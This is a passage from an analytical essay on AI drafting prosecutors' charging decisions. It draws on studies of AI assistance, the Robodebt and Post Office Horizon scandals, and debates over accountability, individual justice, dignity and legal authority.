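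One of the professors defended the trial in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026). The students without AI had 12 pages to read and took about 70 of their 75 minutes on average, so the professor thought they had enough time. The professor conceded that the trial divided the work into unusually neat steps, which may be one reason AI helped. A reader added that applying a known legal test differs from working out what matters in an emotionally and strategically complex case. Public-interest decisions involve both, since the CPS gives its prosecutors seven questions to apply, but a prosecutor still has to realise that the brother matters.

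In the last task, AI revision tended to improve weak memos and make strong ones worse. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, said tiredness and time pressure may have contributed, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. For an office with many inexperienced lawyers, improving weak memos might be worth making some strong ones worse. But an unusual case may need a memo that only the best lawyer would write, and a revision that makes it more ordinary could remove the point that mattered.

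Experiments outside law are more worrying. Grace Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their results at first, but once they lost access to it they did worse and gave up more often. A prosecutor who gives up easily is less likely to keep phoning until they find out who looks after a suspect's brother. But the experiments were short, and people with a professional duty to finish a task may persist longer.

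A logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Weaker solvers may have asked for more help, so the result doesn't establish that the help caused their worse performance.

How people use AI may explain some of the disagreement. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which undergraduates wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then took tests without it. Students who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This pattern is plausible, although if students chose how to use the AI, the keener ones may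 have chosen tutoring. A junior prosecutor could draft the carer's memo alone and then ask a model, "What have I not asked about?" In an office where nobody has time to correct drafts, that might teach more than the present system does.

None of these experiments followed lawyers for years or tested whether people learn to notice a fact missing from a file. The Minnesota professors warn that new lawyers who delegate too much may never learn "to sit with a hard question", but that warning currently rests more on common sense than on data about lawyers.

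### One model in many offices

If AI revision makes good and bad memos more alike, a shared model could also make different offices' decisions more alike. Suppose County A diverts 70 percent of first-time shoplifters and County B diverts 20 percent, because their voters elected prosecutors with different views. Both offices adopt a model that recommends diversion in 40 percent of these cases, and over several years each office moves halfway towards that rate. County A now diverts 55 percent and County B 30 percent. For every 1,000 first-time shoplifters, County A prosecutes 150 more and County B 100 fewer, although neither electorate asked for a change.

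These figures are invented, but Pulvino and colleagues think something similar could happen and that it would threaten democratic control. The United States is the only country that widely elects its local prosecutors. Nineteenth-century reformers wanted prosecutors to answer to the communities where they worked, and voters can still remove one whose priorities they dislike. But if prosecutors rely on a commercial model, some of those priorities come from a company that answers to its investors. A prosecutor elected to replace the old one may subscribe to the same model.

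This argument applies whether a model is harsh or lenient. GPT-3.5-Turbo leaned towards prosecution in Pulvino and colleagues' experiment, but they point out that a more lenient model might frustrate a prosecutor who had promised to be tough on crime. They also worry that a model trained on decades of text may reproduce "War on Drugs" attitudes after a community has abandoned them. They cite research suggesting that some state prosecutors use their discretion to offset racial disparities in the cases police bring them. A model that treats every file alike could weaken that correction.

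Voters might not notice any of this, because prosecutors' offices rarely have to explain their decisions. Pulvino and colleagues call the use of AI in these offices a black box inside another black box, since a lawyer who follows a model may not know why it recommended what it did.

An office can reply that it will put its policy in the model's instructions. A district attorney who has promised not to prosecute first-time thefts under $100, for example, can add that rule to the instruction sent with every file. The policy would reach every draft the same afternoon, which is faster than persuading 200 lawyers to change their habits. If the office published the instruction, voters would know more about its policy than they usually do now.

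Pulvino and colleagues respond that models are too complex and too random for a user to guarantee that the output will reflect the user's values. A guarantee is too strict a standard, since no district attorney can guarantee what 200 assistants will do either. Their experiment also didn't test whether specific instructions would make the output reflect the user's values. They say the model may recommend prosecuting minor offences "without more specific instructions", and a rule against charging thefts under $100 is such an instruction.

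The reply works well for rules like that one but less well for discretion. Suppose the policy is to avoid prosecution where it would cause disproportionate hardship to a suspect's dependants. The policy leaves open how much hardship is disproportionate, so the model's own bias can again affect the recommendation. The developer may also replace the model, and the same instruction could then produce different recommendations. An office could detect this by rerunning a few hundred old cases after every update. A large office could afford that, but many of the more than 2,300 prosecutors' offices in the United States are small and may not be able to.

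Some people would welcome greater uniformity. It is hard to explain to two shoplifters that one got treatment and the other a conviction because they stole on different sides of a county line. The Crown Prosecution Service applies one Code across England and Wales, and nobody elects its prosecutors, so a shared model threatens local democracy less there. Pulvino and colleagues acknowledge that even in the United States, prosecutor elections often work poorly. But if the law should be more uniform, a legislature can make it so in public, and voters can hold its members responsible.

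A shared model also makes mistakes harder to find. When neighbouring offices treat the same offence differently, they can compare results, and one may discover that the other's diversion programme works better. If every office makes the same mistake, comparing their results won't reveal it.

### When the doubt is about every case

A lawyer who disagrees with one recommendation can sign a different decision, but will find it harder to act on a doubt about all of them. After five similar files, for example, a junior prosecutor might suspect that the system never gives any weight to a defendant's dependants. Correcting the fifth file won't change how the system handles the next 5,000. The prosecutor may not know who wrote the system's instructions or who can change them, and a supervisor could reasonably say that five files are too few to show a pattern.

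Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government that kept making decisions in bulk after its own lawyers had raised such a doubt. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, had long compared the income people reported with tax records. A mismatch used to be only the start of an inquiry. Each year, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay details.

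Robodebt reversed this, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department now treated the tax figure as enough to raise a debt unless the person disproved it. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. It left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

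To see how averaging produced a debt, consider again the person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lived on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, which is a simplified version of the real rules.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
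| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 |
| Correct benefit, on that basis | A$500 | A$50 |
| "Overpayment" over 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × 450 = A$5,850 |
| With the 10 percent penalty | A$0 | A$6,435 |

The person owes nothing, but the department demands A$6,435. By law, benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight. Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts*, from a test case, gives the rule for Austudy, a payment to students aged 25 or older.

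To calculate Deanna Amato's debt, the department averaged Amato's income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights, according to The Canberra Times. It sent letters to an old address, added a penalty when no reply came, and seized a tax refund before Amato knew about the debt, as Victoria Legal Aid recounts. The department demanded A$2,754. After Amato sued, it recalculated the overpayment as A$1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid (2019).

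### What the lawyers advised, and why it did not stop the scheme

Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and the law behind it. Lawyers in both departments saw the problem. The table combines the Royal Commission's account with testimony from its hearings, as reported in InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) and InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022).

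| When | Who | Legal view of averaging | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers, Social Services | It might not be consistent with the legislation | Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 from a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer, Social Services | It was allowed "as a last resort"; the advice cited no statute or case | The department gave this advice to the Ombudsman |
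| 2017 | Mark Gladman, a lawyer at Human Services | The argument for it was "weak" | No action |
| From 2017 | Several members of the appeals tribunal | It could not prove a debt on its own | Human Services corrected those debts and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, an outside law firm | It was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill and left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | The Australian Government Solicitor's office | It had no statutory basis where income varied | Human Services sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |
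| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | It could not establish a debt without further evidence | The government conceded Amato's case in November |

The 2014 advice should have been enough. There is no evidence that Social Services passed it on at the time, according to LSJ, but officials at Human Services knew its conclusion. In February 2015 they told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, but by early March the proposal for Cabinet said none was needed. SBS reported from the hearings that Human Services asked for legal advice three times that year but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful.

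Some of this was deception. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It also found that in 2017 Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared the four other people it investigated. It referred nobody for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

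By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, Social Services obtained the favourable advice from a lawyer who had come under pressure, as the Royal Commission later found. When the Ombudsman asked about the conflicting advice from 2014, officials falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme met legal requirements, and from then on ministers cited that report against their critics. In this case a flawed check was worse than none, because officials could use it to answer every later objection.

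Human Services also corrected the debts of people who successfully objected, but kept using averaging. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department complied with the ruling for that one person. It didn't appeal, which might have produced a ruling from a higher level of the tribunal, and the decisions stayed unpublished. A recipient named Masterton brought the first test case in 2019. After the Australian Government Solicitor's office advised that averaging could not establish the debt, Human Services recalculated it to nil in the hope of ending the proceedings.

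The lawyers who did object also had no way to take the matter further. Anne Pulford, a principal legal officer at Social Services, had raised concerns before the department sought advice from Clayton Utz. The firm's draft advice could have been "catastrophic" for the scheme, but InDaily Queensland reports that nobody discussed it afterwards. Anna Fredericks, another principal legal officer there, described the department's culture as "very siloed", according to Lawyers Weekly. Even the Solicitor-General's opinion took six weeks to reach Social Services from Human Services.

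The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that a department that leaves legal advice in draft be required to record why within three months. It also recommended a system for bringing tribunal decisions with wider legal significance to the attention of senior officials. Both measures would help a doubt about one case reach someone who can change how the others are handled.

### The harm and the settlements

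By late January 2017, officials had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of recipients got in touch, so officials could have predicted that most debts would go unchallenged at first. Families who were short of money received demands at Christmas, and some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector.

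The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and has been linked to several suicides. Felicity Button, one of those affected, spoke of people who had divorced, gone bankrupt or lost family members. Holmes wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Some recipients owed money, but the department could not tell them clearly how much or why, and it never established how many of these debts were worth the cost of collecting.

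In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start. Six recipients had brought the action, which covered the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Class members received about A$112 million in 2022.

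The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. The Federal Court approved a second settlement of A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after many of the original demands.

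The Independent puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Roughly three quarters of that is debts the government cancelled or refunded, so compensation for harm is much smaller.

### The Post Office prosecutions

In Britain, reliance on computer records led to criminal convictions. The Post Office, a state-owned company, used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system. When Horizon recorded a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the person running it of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office brought hundreds of prosecutions itself, and public prosecutors brought others. More than 900 people were convicted in cases involving Horizon evidence.

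Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had bugs that could create false shortfalls. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office held much of the evidence defendants needed to challenge that presumption. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a recorded shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

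Here too, a lawyer's warning changed little. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its expert witness had not told the courts about known bugs in the computer system. The convicted people's lawyers did not receive that advice until 2020. Before then, defendants who blamed the computer could appear to be making excuses.

For a charging lawyer, the mistake affected the first of the two questions, whether the evidence was sufficient, but it could also affect the second. A prosecutor who believes that a trusted branch manager has stolen tens of thousands of pounds will count the breach of trust in favour of prosecution, when in fact there was only a software fault.

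### What carries over to AI

Neither Robodebt nor Horizon used machine learning. Robodebt divided a year's income by the number of fortnights, and Horizon kept accounts, so they provide no evidence about how often language models make mistakes, whether models lean towards prosecution, or how readily lawyers follow a well-written memo. Better software also would not have stopped officials from misleading the Ombudsman.

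A current language model might have prevented some of the harm. It could have read a letter about a lost job, noticed that someone's earnings were irregular, and referred the file to an officer. The department could have paid people to do this, as it had before, but the scheme's savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

The two organisations' handling of objections is a more useful comparison. Both treated a computer's output as correct until an individual disproved it, and both could deal with each complaint as an isolated problem. An office that uses AI to draft charging memos could easily do the same. Correcting the memo on the carer helps the carer, but the model will draft the next memo from the same instruction unless someone collects such corrections and has the authority to act on them.

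Objecting to a language model would be harder in one respect. Averaging was a fixed rule that anyone could check with a payslip and a calculator, so a single case was enough to expose it. The government's concession to Amato undermined every debt that rested on averaging alone. A model's default lean appears only across many cases, so a lawyer who suspects one would need hundreds of memos to demonstrate it, including memos from colleagues' files that the lawyer may have no right to see.

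## Where human judgment must remain: the arguments and the replies

An office that distrusts its model could look for a better one, or it could reserve some decisions for people however good the models become. The arguments for reserving decisions rest on accountability, individual justice, dignity and legal authority. A serious counterargument is that human discretion is bad enough for AI to improve on it. Each argument for reserving decisions applies to a different part of the lawyer's work, so which decisions an office should reserve depends on which arguments it accepts.

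### Accountability

Andrews and McCants (2026) make the accountability argument in *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, published in The New Atlantis. One of them was once a trial attorney in the office that handled their main example. In June 2021, a sheriff's deputy in Albuquerque, New Mexico, came across a car driving erratically on an interstate, and someone in it opened fire. The driver escaped, but police later identified and arrested him.

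The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder. In New Mexico that requires proof of a deliberate intent to kill, and courts do not presume intent just because someone fired a gun. The deputy's dashboard camera had recorded the sound of shots but not the suspect. No bullets had hit the deputy's car, although early news reports said they had. The defence could have argued that these were warning shots, or that the noise came from fireworks. The prosecutor instead charged aggravated assault on a peace officer, which was easier to prove and carried a comparable sentence, and won a conviction.

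Andrews and McCants say that Claude and ChatGPT, given only the news report, may recommend different charges and will probably invent evidence such as body-camera footage. That comparison is a little unfair, since the news report was wrong and the prosecutor had the recording. But their main argument doesn't depend on mistakes:

1. The state may punish people only through decisions that someone can explain, defend and correct.
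2. A prosecutor who chooses a charge can do this, and signs the charge.
3. A language model produces plausible text, but nobody can call it to account, and it leaves no record of which rules governed its conclusion.
4. So a person must make the charging decision, however accurate the model becomes.

The best reply starts from Andrews and McCants's concession that none of the prosecutor's reasoning appeared in the complaint or the indictment. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that much state action comes without reasons, including many rulings by trial judges and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. Huq adds that an automated system does have reasons behind it, which people supplied when they chose its goal and data. An office could also keep the file, the instruction, the model version and every draft, which is more than it now keeps of a prosecutor's thinking.

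Even a complete log may not show why the model recommended a charge. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, lists audit trails among the benefits of automation but warns that they help only if officials can understand them.

The argument is therefore right about what prosecutors should be able to do, although it poorly describes how they account for themselves now. If a judge had asked the Albuquerque prosecutor why she didn't charge attempted murder, she could have given the reasons she had considered at the time. A prosecutor who signed a model's memo after a quick read would have to work out the reasons afterwards. This supports requiring lawyers to have their own reasons, but it doesn't show that they must reach them without AI.

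### Would the same answer every time be enough?

Andrews and McCants would allow prosecutors to use AI on four conditions. The office must define the governing terms and rules itself, the same facts must always produce the same output, prosecutors must be able to reconstruct how the system reached that output, and the office must revise the rules when cases expose a fault.

Requiring identical output is less useful than it sounds. Suppose an office charges every shop theft that has video evidence and an admission. This rule is explicit, anyone can audit it, and it always produces the same result. But the office would also have to charge the carer every time, whatever her brother's situation. Robodebt's income averaging was just as consistent as this rule.

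A language model can fail in the same way. In a hypothetical test with invented figures, an office runs the carer's file 20 times through each of two systems, first as the police wrote it and then with a sentence about her brother added.

| | Recommends charging, brother not mentioned | Recommends charging, brother mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| System B | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

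System B fails the demand for identical output that system A meets, but only system B's recommendations changed when the file mentioned the brother. Andrews and McCants would still be right to reject system B as it stands, because one carer in five would face a charge by chance. The office could fix that by running each file 20 times and taking the majority answer. System B would then recommend charging the carer when the file doesn't mention the brother and not charging her when it does. Consistency is easy to add, so an office should also check that the answer changes when a relevant fact does.

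Revising the rules after a fault would help more, since the office could add dependants to its policy, but someone would first have to discover a case like the carer's.

Andrews and McCants also suggest using AI to compare decisions with approved policy and flag departures, which prosecutors would have to explain. That could expose a prosecutor who is harsher than the policy allows. But in an office that normally charges shop theft, a prosecutor would have to explain sparing the carer but not charging her. The office could offset this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of ordinary charges.

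### Individual justice

Aristotle thought that general statements could not always be right about human behaviour, and *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) uses the remark to explain individual justice. German lawyers have a word for it, *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

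1. Justice requires deciding a case on its own particulars, including those no rule or data field anticipated.
2. An algorithm decides by generalising from earlier cases.
3. A person can look for more information about the individual and can recognise a new kind of mitigating circumstance.
4. So a person must be able to decide the case.

Huq replies that people generalise too, and that good judgment often consists of sound generalisations. A developer can also give a system evidence about the individual. If the system keeps missing the same kind of fact, Huq would rather correct it for everybody than have officials correct its decisions one person at a time.

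Huq's test case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq argues that the state owes Taylor a better system rather than a right to human review, because human reviewers also reverse correct decisions, and the people who ask for review may be those with money and knowledge, not those with the best case.

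This reply is strong where the law lists everything that counts. If a benefit depends only on income and age, an unusual life story is irrelevant. The reply is weaker for a charging decision, because the CPS tells prosecutors that its seven public-interest questions are not exhaustive. Huq also conceded that machine decisions are unsuitable for questions with an ethical element, and expected this to remain so for the foreseeable future. But Huq wrote in 2020 about predictive systems, before lawyers had today's language models.

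Huq takes one version of the individual-justice argument more seriously. He illustrates it with a laptop that shows a blue screen 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of those odds, while a friend believes it because they are looking at it. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen itself, so if the screen turns out not to have been blue, the friend may have a problem with their eyesight, whereas the owner was just unlucky.

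Odds may be good enough for predicting whether someone will miss a court date, but blaming someone for a past act is different. Suppose nine in ten shoplifters in a town are not desperate. A system that classified the carer as not desperate on that basis would usually be right about people like her, but it would classify her the same way even if she hadn't eaten for two days. Huq doubts that this problem justifies a general right to a human decision, since a machine can use individual evidence and a person can rely on odds. The problem does justify insisting that whoever decides has looked at this woman's circumstances.

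Binns accepts that human review can lead to unequal treatment. If reviewers examine some files closely and approve others with little scrutiny, the people in the second group get less justice than those in the first.

### When an office starts to value what the machine can do

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, have a different worry, which applies even if the AI gets every case right. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which puts standardisation first. They expect AI adjudication to encourage a shift towards codified justice and then to benefit from that shift, because people will come to value what the machines do well.

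Cost explains much of the shift toward codified justice. According to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, codified justice promises to be a cheap alternative to equitable justice, which is expensive. The shift began before AI, for instance with US federal sentencing guidelines and the grids officials use for disability benefits. Re and Solow-Niederman fear that the legal system will become harder to understand, more dependent on data, and more alienating and disillusioning for the public. In a prosecutor's office, a manager who sees a consistency score every month might start to treat an exception for someone's brother as a quality problem.

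Sales describes a British case in which officials did something similar. For Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, the government counted the wages a claimant received in each monthly assessment period, because a computer could do that easily. Some employees were usually paid near the end of the period. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employer paid them on another day, so two months' wages could fall into one period. Their benefit then dropped sharply, although they had earned no more than usual. The government defended the rule as necessary for automating millions of awards. In *Johnson* (2020) the Court of Appeal held that the rule was irrational.

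The software in *Johnson* was simple and the fault lay in the regulations, so the case provides little evidence about language models. If anything, a language model should reduce the pressure to ignore awkward facts. The equitable justice that AI might displace may also involve less case-by-case judgment than the name suggests. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using a few cues could accurately model judges' bail decisions.

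### Dignity

Buckland, in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, recalls being told at the end of judicial training not to lose sight of one's humanity, meaning one's experience as a person and not just as a lawyer. Buckland is a British politician and part-time judge. The dignity argument develops that advice into a claim about what suspects are entitled to:

1. A decision to prosecute or spare someone treats that person as a responsible agent who had reasons for acting.
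2. Respect for such a person requires a decision-maker who can grasp their situation, including what it is like to be hungry, frightened or responsible for somebody else.
3. A machine cannot grasp this.
4. So a machine's decision wrongs the person even if the outcome is right.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how people judge algorithmic decisions. Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms get their authority from knowledge about populations, whereas legal authority has traditionally rested on a claim to know the individual.

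A sceptic can answer that prosecutors hardly ever meet the people whose cases they decide. A busy lawyer reads the carer's file for a few minutes. People also grasp some situations more easily than others. A prosecutor who has looked after a disabled relative will probably see the carer's difficulty at once, but may have no sympathy for a 19-year-old who steals to pay a drug debt. Huq argues that more room for empathy also means more room for prejudice, and that large impersonal institutions such as Britain's National Health Service have done more for people than the kindness of individual officials.

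Opinion research doesn't settle the matter either, because people may feel respected by a light review, like the one Chen and colleagues tested, in which nobody tries very hard to understand them.

The claim that machines can't grasp a situation can mean two things. Buckland illustrates human judgment with King Solomon, who proposed cutting a child in half, then gave the child to the woman who would rather lose it than see it die. Solomon's test worked because he could predict how a mother would react, and a current language model could probably predict that too. If grasping a situation means understanding how people behave in it, the claim is already doubtful. If it means being a creature that can go hungry or lose a brother, better prediction won't help, and the claim is very hard to prove or refute. This second meaning also seems to matter more for a murder charge than for a parking fine,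 where most people would happily accept a correct answer from a machine.

Part of the argument doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds. Sales cites a UK Supreme Court ruling that fair procedure reflects people's sense of themselves as responsible agents, who should have a chance to take part in decisions about them. Taking part would also help the carer in a practical way, because she is the person who knows about her brother.

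### Legal authority

Legislation usually gives a power to a particular office-holder. The High Court's *Castle v Crown Prosecution Service* (2014) shows how far English law lets others use that power. Castle had driven at 59 miles per hour on a stretch of the M62 motorway where signs set a limit of 50. Parliament had given the Secretary of State for Transport the power to restrict traffic there, but a team leader at the Highways Agency had signed the order, and the agency chose the limit from hour to hour. Castle argued that this made the limit unlawful.

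The court dismissed the appeal, applying the *Carltona* principle, named after a 1943 case about a factory the government had requisitioned. Ministers have too many functions to perform in person, so responsible officials perform them, and in law the official's decision is the minister's own. The court did not regard this as delegation. The arrangement is acceptable because the minister answers to Parliament, including for giving important work to someone too junior.

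*Castle* concerns speed limits, and the Crown Prosecution Service was involved only because it had prosecuted the driver. The judgment does not decide who may make a charging decision. Crown Prosecutors don't need the *Carltona* principle for that, since the Prosecution of Offences Act 1985 gives them the Director of Public Prosecutions' powers over starting and conducting cases. But the reasoning in *Castle* supplies the materials for an argument about software:

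1. The law gives a power to an office-holder who must answer for its use.
2. Officials may use a minister's power because they are responsible people whom the minister chooses and answers for.
3. Software holds no office and bears no responsibility.
4. So software may not make the decision unless the legislature has allowed it.

The best reply also comes from *Castle*, where one of the judges, Mr Justice Cranston, thought it unlikely that the Secretary of State knew the details of an order made in their name. If a minister can lawfully "decide" something without knowing about it, it isn't obvious why a decision by a well-tested system, for which the minister also answers, should be any worse than one by an official. But English courts have so far extended the principle only to people, and *Forsey v The Northern Derbyshire Magistrates' Court* (2017) restates that the official must be suitably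 qualified. A court would have to decide what "suitably qualified" means for a model.

In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement, including interest. Daly reports in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that most of the judges held there had been no decision, because producing the letter had not involved "a mental process of reaching a conclusion". The dissenting judge, Kerr, thought this out of date and observed that complex decisions without human mental processes were quickly becoming unexceptional (Huggins, 2021).

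The requirement that a human mind make the decision worked against the citizen in *Pintarich*, because it meant the tax office had never decided to forgo the interest. Likewise, if a system sent the carer a letter saying the state would take no action, and a court held that nobody had made that decision, she might still be prosecuted. People who want to require human decisions should probably also require the state to honour a favourable letter even if no human made the decision in it.

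Daly notes that a statute authorising automated decisions would undercut the reasoning in *Pintarich*, though it would not show that the system was fair. The argument from legal authority also does little to stop a lawyer from relying on AI, because when a prosecutor signs a memo written by a model, the authorised official has formally made the decision. Courts generally bar officials from letting someone else dictate their decisions, but a signature shows very little about who did the thinking.

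### The case that AI would do better

A common defence of automation is that people decide badly and machines can decide better. Solove and Matsumi (2024) sceptically call this the "Awful Human Argument", but the evidence that people decide badly is hard to dismiss. Buckland cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Huq reports that after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

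In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. They separate it from bias, which is an average error in one direction, and they combine the two:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a careful panel agrees that hardship should count for 6 out of 10 in a certain kind of case. Lawyers give it 5.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so their mean squared error is 0.5² + 2² = 4.25. A model that always gives hardship a weight of 5 has an error of 1² + 0² = 1. A model that always gives it 4 has an error of 2² + 0² = 4, which is also lower than the lawyers' error, even though this model undervalues hardship in every case and some of the lawyers would have given it 6 or more.

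The formula assumes that a right answer exists. When two prosecutors decide differently because their voters wanted different policies, the difference is not simply noise. But few people would defend a difference that depends on which lawyer happened to get the case. An office can measure that kind of noise without AI by having ten of its lawyers separately assess the same 20 files.

The practical case for AI, made by Florida International University researcher Besiki Luka Kutateladze in the Gordon Institute's *AI Is Here to Stay. Prosecutors Should Adopt Its Metrics Prowess*, is stronger still. In Cook County, Illinois, according to Kutateladze, misdemeanours go to court without review by a prosecutor. AI could look for cases that a prosecutor would dismiss. It could also search past decisions for outliers and racial disparities, and compare prosecutors' decisions with what a model would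 have recommended.

An invented example shows why the missing review matters. Suppose police file 10,000 misdemeanour cases, of which 3,000 will eventually end in dismissal. A tool flags 2,000 of the 10,000, and a prosecutor who reads only those drops 1,200 of them immediately. Those 1,200 people are spared weeks of waiting, and in some cases jail. The other 8,000 cases proceed as they would have without the tool. The tool can miss most of the cases that will end in dismissal and still do good, because in this office it isn't replacing anyone's judgment.

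Kutateladze expects lawyers to object that every case is unique, and answers that algorithms can be sophisticated enough to allow for this. The article does not test that claim. The factors it proposes for finding dismissible cases are evidentiary and legal, so they would not flag the carer's case for dismissal, given the video and her admission. Comparing prosecutors' decisions with a model's recommendations can also mislead. If a prosecutor spares people whom the model recommends charging, someone has to read the files to find out whether the prosecutor is showing favouritism or the model gives hardship too little weight.

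Solove and Matsumi are also sceptical of what they call the "Better Together Argument", that machines will improve human decisions by assisting them. They warn that algorithms change the nature of a decision. In the field trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, however, risk scores made little difference to judges' error rates.

### What better models would change

Some of these arguments depend on the faults of present systems and would weaken as models improve.

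| Argument | What a better model could put right | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Invented facts, unstable answers, poor records | Somebody must answer for the decision, with reasons of their own |
| Individual justice | Blindness to facts that no data field anticipated | Facts that nobody collected; offices that come to value only consistency |
| Dignity | Misunderstanding of how people behave | The objection to judgment by something that cannot share a human situation |
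| Legal authority | Nothing | All of it, until a legislature changes the law |

The individual-justice argument is weakening fastest. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's judgment, a rigid judgment that ignored the circumstances, and one that rested on unsupported grounds. GPT-5.6's outcome was closest to the court's in 94 percent of 128 test cases. In seven of the other eight, it was closest to the rigid judgment.

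So a strong model can take circumstances into account, although its few errors tend toward ignoring them. But Tu and colleagues gave the models each case's background, along with the statutes and comparable precedents, and asked them to choose a charge and an outcome for someone already before a court. A prosecutor has to decide whether there should be a court case at all, often from a file that lacks the background, and even a better model could not consider the brother if nobody had asked about him.

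An office could also use software to send every suspect a short message asking who depends on them and how a conviction would harm them, and a model could sort the replies. This would probably find more dependents like the brother than most offices find now. It would further weaken the individual-justice argument but would not affect the accountability argument, because a lawyer would still have to decide how much weight to give the brother's situation.

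The case for AI as a corrective gets stronger as models improve, but better performance can't settle every question. If two offices disagree about how much hardship should count, a more capable model has no neutral way to show that one of them is right. If the model applied one answer to both, its developers would be making a policy decision that in some places belongs to an elected prosecutor.

### Where to draw the line

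The most common proposal is to divide cases by what is at stake. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* describes a tiered system in which AI handles low-level cases and people can appeal to a human reviewer. A £40 theft would go to the lowest tier, and the carer could appeal only if she understood the decision and realised that her brother was relevant. Her job and her brother make her case serious, but an office that sorts cases by offence would miss this.

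The division has a deeper problem in criminal work. Prosecutors have little discretion over a murder when the evidence is strong, because a prosecution almost always follows, but they have much more over a small theft. Assigning serious offences to people and minor ones to AI would therefore give AI the cases where mercy often changes the outcome. Measuring stakes by the effect on the person would avoid this, but the office would have to find out what that effect would be before deciding who should handle the case.

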